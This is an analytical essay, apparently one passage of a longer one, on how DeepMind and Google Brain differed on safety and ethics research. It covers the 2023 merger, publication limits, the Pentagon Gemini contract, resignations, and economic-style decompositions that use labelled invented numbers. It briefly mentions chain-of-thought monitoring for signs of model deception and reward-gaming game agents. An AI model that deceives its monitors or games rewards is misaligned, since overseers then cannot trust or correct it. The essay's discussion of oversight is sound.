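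This was a mixed change for people worried about the independence of ethics research. Researchers who sit near the developers can find problems earlier and may get better access to unreleased models, but they also answer to managers who want to release those models. The merger put the remaining members of Brain's ethics group in the same lab as DeepMind's safety researchers for the first time, though it is unclear how many of the original dozen were left.

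Pichai ended the same memo by warning staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Employees had been holding sit-ins at its offices, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Two years later, the most determined protests came from Google DeepMind staff.

The lab was also taking on more products. Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google's DeepMind for faster progress* describes the transfer of AI Studio and the Gemini API, which outside programmers use to build on Google's models. By August 2026 Google DeepMind was also responsible for the Gemini app, which had more than 950 million monthly users. The lab no longer had DeepMind's earlier distance from products, which may have been one reason why DeepMind's researchers could publish a long list of the risks of language models before the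 merger when Gebru could not.

### Tighter rules on publishing

In April 2025 seven current and former research scientists described a new system for approving papers at DeepMind. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which carries an extract from the original report, the lab would wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look worse than other models.

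The new publication rules broke with both labs' habits. Brain had published the Transformer, and DeepMind had built its reputation on papers in leading journals. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said. The rules were more like the sensitive-topics review that Google had introduced in 2020.

The reported motive for publishing less was commercial advantage, though someone who shares Legg's fears might still welcome it in part, since sharing fewer ways to build powerful AI could slow a dangerous race. The reluctance to make Gemini look bad could directly harm safety research, because researchers can't warn outsiders about a fault in the company's main model if their managers won't let them describe it.

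The rules did not stop the lab from publishing on long-term danger. Within days of the report, it released a 145-page paper on AGI safety. According to Nolan (2025) in Fortune, the lab warned in the paper that AGI could arrive by 2030 and cause "severe harm". The paper is strong evidence that the subject still had support inside the lab, but weaker evidence of openness, because a warning about future systems is less awkward for Google than a list of Gemini's current faults.

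### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Fourteen months earlier it had dropped the ban on weapons work from its AI Principles. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter urging Pichai to reconsider, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026).

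OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. A company could therefore refuse, but Google had good reason to fear the consequences.

According to press reports, the contract includes a statement that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust the model's safety filters if the government asks. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the lab, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

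Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the lab's AI safety team, resigned in June because of the deal. By his account, he had tried for months to prevent it. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Dean. He also wrote a 25-page proposal to bar Google from supplying AI for selecting and attacking targets without human control, or for turning bulk data into profiles of people who were not under investigation. Seven senior staff would review military contracts, but only as advisers. Google would have to tell its AI employees each year if it had overruled them.

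Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, and Turner says he never received their assessment. He may not know everything that happened to the proposal, and he left out what was said in his private conversations. Still, his account is a specific example of a safety researcher taking a detailed plan to DeepMind's founder without success.

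Turner's technical objection was that a classified network would probably have no staff trained to monitor Gemini's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on an answer. Safety researchers check this reasoning for signs of deception, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, discusses the practice. Turner was guessing how the military would install Gemini, but if he was right, the contract would put the model to use without one of the lab's main safeguards.

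The affair also allows a rough comparison between the leaders of the two former labs. DeepMind's founders had obtained a promise from Google on military use in 2014. In 2018, two of them, Hassabis and Legg, signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as did Dean, a founder of Brain. In March 2026 Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, and Turner describes him as the only Google executive who acted publicly. The comparison is rough because Turner had encouraged Dean to sign the brief, and Hassabis or Legg may have objected in private.

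Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg saw records that mentioned an internal ethics review, though Google's official reason was a lack of resources. Reviewers can easily recognise a drone swarm as a weapon, but they have much less to judge when a contract lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, since Google may never learn how the model is used.

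The Pentagon deal also led a group of London staff to start a union campaign in May, the first formal attempt to unionise a leading AI lab. Nolan traced their anger to the removal of the weapons ban in February 2025. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

### Hassabis steps back and Dean leaves

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

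Hassabis wrote that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to help get the next steps right for humanity. This is close to the reason he and Legg originally gave for caring about safety, and he may be able to do more about it without a lab to run. But he gave up day-to-day control of the organisation that builds Google's most powerful models, and now advises the people who run it.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They thought losing the chief executive's post would reduce the lab's independence. One called the change a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. It is too early to know whether the lab will keep its research autonomy, but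 its head is now one of Pichai's senior vice presidents and does not have the title of chief executive.

Dean's departure became public the same day. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Dean was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, an Alphabet-backed company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company his team could make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest. In Google's and Nolan's accounts, he did not connect his departure with the Pentagon contract.

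Brain's longtime leader had left, and the new head of the lab had worked at DeepMind for 13 years. If DeepMind's influence on safety depended only on having its own people in charge, that influence should have survived the reorganisation.

### The move to global affairs

Later that month, Google told about 90 AI responsibility staff that they would move from Google DeepMind to global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gives the date as early September. According to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, these staff tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically, so the move included some work on catastrophic misuse as well as research on everyday harm.

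Some staff feared they would lose their independence and their access to Gemini's developers. Without that access, they said, they might not know which questions to ask. Several were worried enough to request transfers to research teams that were staying in the lab, but Google refused.

Google replied that many of its teams worked on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products. This is plausible to a point, because most of the Responsible Innovation team had already moved to global affairs in 2024. But Pichai had moved other responsibility teams into Google DeepMind that year so that they would be near the people building the models, which is essentially the argument employees made in their 2026 objection.

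A team's place in the company does not determine whether it does good work. A useful test will be whether the transferred staff can still examine new versions of Gemini before release and delay a launch when they find something dangerous. Google did not promise either in its statement.

### What stayed in Google DeepMind

The AGI safety team appears to have stayed. Neither account of the transfer mentions the team, and in September two departing researchers described recent AGI safety work at the lab. The team's current size is hard to establish. The 90 people who moved belonged to a different group, so that figure doesn't indicate how large the team is.

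The team's subject matter is better documented. Besides the long AGI safety paper, the merged lab has published several versions of the Frontier Safety Framework and interpretability research on its Gemma models, including disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in 2025. This work recognisably continues what DeepMind's safety researchers did before the merger, although they now study large language models more than programs moving around small grids.

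Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who had worked on AGI safety and alignment, announced his resignation on 14 September. The Express Tribune's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026), a Reuters story, reports his view that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time to prevent it might be running out. He called on companies to coordinate and slow down.

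Josh Engels of the AGI safety team had recently left for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Engels worried about companies using AI to build ever more capable successors before anyone knew how to make the process safe. He had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The dates of these resignations and the reasons for them don't support blaming Hassabis's new role or the transfer of the responsibility staff. Chughtai's LinkedIn profile shows that he left in July, before Google announced either change. Engels said he had enjoyed his job at the lab. Both directed their warnings at the whole industry, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a similar warning days before Chughtai's announcement. Some Google DeepMind contracts have restricted criticism of the company, which could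 have made departing staff more careful, but Turner had criticised it at length in June.

The resignations show that Google DeepMind still employed people who believed, as Legg did in 2011, that AI might cause human extinction, and that working on safety there had not convinced them the danger was under control.

### Did the mission depend on DeepMind's autonomy?

DeepMind's founding safety mission arguably limited Google only while DeepMind was largely independent. After the merger, Google dropped its ban on weapons work, moved responsibility staff closer to its lobbyists and replaced the chief executive with a manager under Pichai. The Pentagon contract is the best evidence for this view, because DeepMind's founders had specifically asked for protection against military use.

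The timing doesn't fit that argument neatly. DeepMind's autonomy was already weak before 2023, because Google had refused it a more independent legal structure and its ethics board was not known to have stopped anything. But its safety researchers kept working through the merger and for at least three years afterwards.

Hassabis has defended giving up formal protections. He told the author of a book about DeepMind that he doubted a board would act well in a crisis, and had decided instead to earn Google's trust and take part in its decisions. He may well be right about boards, but the Pentagon contract also tested his alternative, and his place among Google's leaders produced no binding limit on autonomous weapons that outsiders have been able to identify.

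The mission seems to have had a more lasting effect on research. DeepMind brought Legg and an established safety team into the merged lab, while Brain had probably never had such a team. The simplest explanation for their continued work on the dangers of AGI is that it carried over from DeepMind. That explanation is less certain because OpenAI and Anthropic also study severe risks, and competition with them might have pushed Google to build a similar team by 2026 even if it had never bought DeepMind.

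There is therefore much better evidence that the mission influences what Google DeepMind studies than that it influences what Google allows others to do with its models. A safety team can survive a merger if its managers value and fund its research. To stop a contract or a launch, the team also needs authority over the people who want it to go ahead, and no public evidence shows that DeepMind's safety researchers had that authority before or after the merger.

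## Do the differences come from DeepMind's mission or from something else?

DeepMind's mission probably explains most of the gap in long-term safety research, but much less of the difference in how the two labs treated awkward papers. DeepMind was also more independent than Brain, further from Google's products, and more interested in programs that play games. The labs also influenced each other, which distorts the comparison.

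### Splitting up the gap

Economists have a similar problem when they study an event that affects one country. The best comparators are often its neighbours, but the event tends to affect them too. *The inclusive synthetic control method* (Di Stefano and Mellace, 2024) splits the resulting error into two parts, one from a poor match between the country and its comparators and the other from the event's effect on the comparators.

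Di Stefano and Mellace use German reunification as their example. To estimate how it changed West German incomes, earlier researchers compared West Germany with a weighted average of other countries, in which Austria had a weight of 0.42. If reunification had lowered Austrian incomes by $1,000 a person (an invented figure), that average would have been $420 too low. But leaving Austria out made the match with West Germany much worse, and the estimated loss was about 42% larger than when Di Stefano and Mellace kept Austria and corrected for the effect on it. A comparator that the event has affected can therefore be worth keeping, and the same argument supports using Brain.

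For the labs, let $D$ be the share of DeepMind's researchers who work on long-term safety and $B$ the share at Brain. Then

$$D - B = M + C - S$$

where $M$ is the effect of DeepMind's mission, $C$ is the effect of everything else that raised DeepMind's share (including anything it learned from Brain), and $S$ is the amount that DeepMind's presence added to Brain's share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind puts 5% of its researchers on long-term safety and Brain puts 1%, an observed gap of 4 percentage points. If half of Brain's share exists only because of DeepMind, Google without DeepMind would have had 0.5%, and the gap would have been 4.5 points. If DeepMind's autonomy explains 1 point of that gap, its mission explains the other 3.5.

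Di Stefano and Mellace could calculate their correction because they had data from before reunification. DeepMind had its mission from the start, so there is no earlier data on how closely the labs would have matched without it.

Even the 5% and the 1% would be hard to replace with real figures, because a count of teams by name would miss Brain's robustness work. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a careers guide by an engineer at Brain, lists two DeepMind teams that were hiring: Technical AGI Safety, and Safe and Robust AI, which worked on robustness and on verifying how neural networks behave. According to the guide, Google AI had no "AI Safety" team, but it did research on robustness, security, interpretability and learning from human feedback.

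Some researchers doubt that safety research can be counted separately from other research. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind thought the line between the two was blurry because robustness and alignment problems appear throughout machine learning, according to a podcast summary that Bensinger quotes in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*.

### People who chose DeepMind over Brain

Anyone who worried about advanced AI had a good reason to choose DeepMind, where a founder shared the worry and a safety team was hiring. Each one who would otherwise have joined Brain raised the share of employees with this worry at DeepMind and lowered it at Brain, so Brain looks less interested in safety than it would have without DeepMind.

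Fernández-Morales, Oganisian and Lee (2025), in *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators*, describe the same distortion in Philadelphia's 2017 tax on sweetened drinks. Sales fell in the city and rose just outside it, probably because people crossed the boundary to shop. Comparing the city with its neighbours would exaggerate the tax's effect, since each purchase that moved across the boundary lowered the city's sales and raised its neighbours'. Baltimore is a better comparator because it resembles Philadelphia but is too far away for Philadelphia's residents to shop there to avoid the tax.

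Suppose that DeepMind also attracted people who would have raised Brain's share by 1 point. The calculation changes as follows, again with invented numbers:

| | Influence on Brain only | Influence and recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's share | 5% | 5% |
| Brain's actual share | 1% | 1% |
| Brain's share without DeepMind | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Corrected gap | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Part due to autonomy | 1 point | 1 point |
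| Part due to the mission | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |

DeepMind's mission could have attracted safety researchers without increasing the total amount of safety research. Suppose DeepMind had 50 safety researchers, 10 of whom would otherwise have done the same work at Brain. The mission would still explain why those 10 were at DeepMind, but attracting them would not have added to the total.

The known moves only partly fit this pattern. Irving, Amodei and Olah all left Brain for OpenAI, and only Irving later joined DeepMind. Catherine Olsson moved from OpenAI to Brain before joining Anthropic. If Brain lost safety-minded people to a competitor, it was more often OpenAI than DeepMind.

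DeepMind may have contributed indirectly to those losses. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quotes his account of a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman attended and later backed OpenAI, and Hassabis was angry that they had used what they heard there. If Google had never bought DeepMind, OpenAI might have started later or not at all, and Amodei might have stayed at Brain. This is highly speculative, but if it is right, Brain's record understates what Google could have done without DeepMind.

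### How the labs influenced each other

DeepMind had little documented influence on Brain's long-term safety work. Legg and his colleague Laurent Orseau gave detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems*. A year later, after Amodei had moved to OpenAI, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Legg, Amodei and others, cited that paper. The 2017 paper's method was cheap to copy, because 5,000 judgements took a person about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. By November 2018, Google AI was also studying how systems learn from human feedback. This could reflect DeepMind's influence, but researchers at Google might have taken up the subject anyway.

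In ethics, more of the documented influence ran from Brain to DeepMind. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, includes a model card, a format that Mitchell and Gebru's group had proposed, and a datasheet, which records what a training dataset contains. Simonite explains that Gebru had developed datasheets with colleagues at Microsoft before she joined Google. DeepMind should share any credit for this openness with people whom Google had by then forced out of Brain.

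The labs also worked together on detecting diabetic eye disease, according to Tom's Hardware, although the distance between California and London limited how closely they could collaborate. Like Suleyman, the well-known security engineer Ben Laurie moved from DeepMind to Google, where he had worked before. From June 2018 the same AI Principles covered both labs, but it is unclear whether Google's sensitive-topics review applied to DeepMind.

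How much long-term safety work Brain would have done without DeepMind also depends on whether anyone else at the top of Google would have pressed for it. *Book review* describes tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017 and calls Pichai "a bit myopic" about AI's potential. Google's founders took the technology more seriously, but Larry Page reportedly considered it speciesist to worry about AI replacing humanity. If these descriptions are fair, the push for a long-term safety team at Google would have had to come from its researchers.

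### Distance from products

If distance from products explains why the labs treated critics differently, Brain's researchers should have met the most resistance when they wrote about Google's own technology, and DeepMind's should have lost freedom as they moved closer to products. Both happened. Product leaders objected to "Stochastic Parrots", and former researchers said that after the merger the lab was reluctant to publish work that made Gemini look bad.

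Gebru's earlier career provides another test. She was working at Microsoft in 2018 when she and Joy Buolamwini published their study of errors in face analysis services, including Microsoft's. She had given her bosses little warning. According to Simonite, a product manager asked her some questions, and Microsoft's research lab then promoted a newspaper article about the study on its homepage. Microsoft was known for keeping its research division fairly separate from the business.

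Microsoft had no founding safety mission, yet it tolerated an embarrassing paper from a researcher whom Google later forced out over a different paper. The cases differ because search mattered far more to Google's income than face analysis did to Microsoft's. Still, they show that separating research from the business can protect critics even when a company isn't motivated by fear of AGI.

Distance explains much less about DeepMind's safety team. It can free researchers to choose unusual subjects, but it doesn't explain why they would choose off switches or reward hacking in particular.

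### Autonomy and location

If DeepMind's safety work depended on its autonomy, it should have weakened as Google took more control. Some of the oversight bodies fit this prediction. DeepMind's panel of health reviewers closed when Google took over Streams, and the magazine 1843 reported that the partner hospitals got only three days' notice of the change. The technical safety team doesn't fit the prediction, because it continued after the merger.

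Brain's location was no worse than DeepMind's. From London, DeepMind could recruit in Europe away from its Californian rivals and work with safety researchers in Oxford. But Brain was in the San Francisco Bay Area, and 80,000 Hours advised people who wanted engineering jobs in AI safety that they would usually have to move there or to London.

Autonomy is also a doubtful confounder because the mission partly caused it. Hassabis insisted that DeepMind remain in London and spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would keep it separate. Some of those terms concerned the danger of AGI, although many founders are reluctant to give up control for more ordinary reasons. In the invented example, autonomy explained 1 point of the gap. If half of that autonomy existed because the founders feared AI, the mission's effect rises from 3.5 points to 4.

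### Games, language and search

DeepMind's early programs learned by trying to maximize a score, so their designers could hardly avoid problems with rewards. The magazine 1843 described a DeepMind program that learned to send the ball behind the wall of blocks in the Atari game Breakout, but would fail if someone moved the bat even slightly higher on the screen. It also pointed out that life rarely provides a score as clear as a game's. A lab that wanted to use such programs outside games had practical reasons to study distributional shift and human feedback, even if nobody there feared human extinction.

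Brain worked on classifiers, translation and language, where biased data and insulting text are the more obvious problems. If each lab's concerns came from the technology it worked on, DeepMind should have started to resemble Brain when it moved into language, and to some extent it did. *Scaling Language Models* has a section on toxicity and bias between groups, subjects that had little relevance to a program moving around a grid.

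DeepMind's research on games helps to explain which safety problems it studied first, but not why it employed a permanent team to study them. Its researchers kept working on long-term safety after the company moved into language research. Facebook's AI lab also trained programs to play Go and StarCraft, but it is not known to have had a comparable safety team at the time.

DeepMind's research priorities may also explain why, in January 2020, it had no chatbot like Meena, which Brain withheld. *Book review* argues that DeepMind undervalued engineering and, around 2019, underestimated how much language models would improve with size, so it fell behind for a while. Its lack of a similar chatbot could therefore reflect a misjudgement about the technology and shouldn't count as restraint.

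### Management and individuals

The most direct comparison by a former employee concerns management. In Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), a researcher recently laid off from Brain contrasts its "bottom-up" culture with DeepMind's "top-down" one and predicts that the two will clash after the merger. The essay gives several reasons why Google paid for Brain's open-ended research, including prestige, useful discoveries and a supply of experts who could respond to surprises, but it does not list safety among them.

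A bottom-up lab should produce good papers on whatever interests its members, but have trouble sustaining a subject that few of them care about. *Concrete Problems* and its aftermath fit that description. Modern Descartes adds that, for some time, promotion for Google's researchers depended on whether outsiders recognised their work as significant. Long-term safety had a small audience in machine learning in 2016, so it was probably a risky specialty for someone who wanted promotion.

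However, Brain could support a standing team when someone organised one, as Mitchell did with the Ethical AI team. A few individuals may therefore explain some of the difference, though not necessarily all of it, since Legg stayed at DeepMind and Amodei left Brain.

That explanation works well for Brain, but it is hardly a separate explanation from the mission at DeepMind, because the mission was what Legg and his co-founders believed. They also had the authority to hire people for it.

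The effects of mission and management are also hard to separate because they may depend partly on each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a founder's fear of AI adds 1 percentage point to the share of safety research in a bottom-up lab and 4 points in a top-down one, while top-down management adds nothing without the fear. At a lab with both features, 3 of the 4 points exist only because the features occur together, so no calculation can determine how many of those 3 come from the mission.

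### Remote dangers and present flaws

Companies may find it easier to let researchers discuss future disasters than faults in products they already sell, and a warning about AGI can even make a lab sound important. If so, we would expect Google to have tolerated long-term safety research at both labs and interfered with research on present harms at both.

Google's commercial interests may explain some of the differences. Google encouraged *Concrete Problems* at Brain and later let Google DeepMind publish a long paper on AGI. The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots" and the edits to papers on recommendation and translation involved technology that Google used in its products. DeepMind also published findings on Gopher's toxic and biased behaviour, but Gopher was not a commercial product.

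The main evidence against this explanation comes from DeepMind. Some of its researchers told the magazine 1843 that they had to fight through several layers of approval before submitting a paper. DeepMind thought it had to be careful not to scare the public about AGI. This caution is consistent with Maini's later claim about a ban on public talk of extinction risk.

DeepMind had a strong incentive to protect its image. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. The magazine 1843 described good publicity as one of Hassabis's main sources of leverage over Google. DeepMind's main asset was its reputation for building general AI, so a frightening statement about general AI could be as awkward for it as a faulty product was for the search business. Despite DeepMind's founding mission, both labs were nervous about criticism of whatever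 they depended on.

### Would another lab be a better comparator?

Microsoft Research and Facebook's AI lab were less exposed to DeepMind than Brain was, but also less like it. Fernández-Morales and colleagues deal with this trade-off by giving each possible comparator a score:

$$u = \kappa \times \text{similarity} + (1 - \kappa) \times \text{distance}$$

Similarity and distance both run from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ sets the weight on similarity. The method measures distance on a map, but for AI labs it would have to mean distance from DeepMind's influence. Suppose, using invented figures, that Brain scores 0.8 for similarity and 0.1 for distance, and Microsoft Research scores 0.6 for both. With equal weights, Microsoft scores higher, at 0.6 to Brain's 0.45. Brain is the better choice only if similarity gets more than about 71% of the weight.

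Microsoft Research is especially useful for judging how companies treat critics, since its separation from the business resembled DeepMind's and it had no founding safety mission. It is a less independent comparison after Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Facebook's lab is useful for testing the effect of doing research on games. But its founder, Yann LeCun, has publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival, so comparing the two labs would probably overstate the effect of DeepMind having a founder who worries about it.

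Like DeepMind, OpenAI had both a safety mission and an early safety team. Google AI had no such team. The 80,000 Hours guide mentions Facebook and Microsoft only as companies with one-year training programmes, which is weak evidence that they had no safety teams either. So among these five labs, the two with safety missions were apparently the two with safety teams.

That pattern supports the mission as an explanation, but five labs is a small sample. If two of the five had acquired safety teams by chance, there would have been a one in ten chance that those two were DeepMind and OpenAI. The labs were also not independent, since OpenAI was partly a reaction to DeepMind and hired Amodei from Brain.

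DeepMind and OpenAI also shared the ambition to build AGI. A lab that expects to build AGI has a reason to study how to control it, even if its founders are optimists. The best comparison would be with a large lab that set out to build AGI without fearing it, but Brain was not founded to build AGI.
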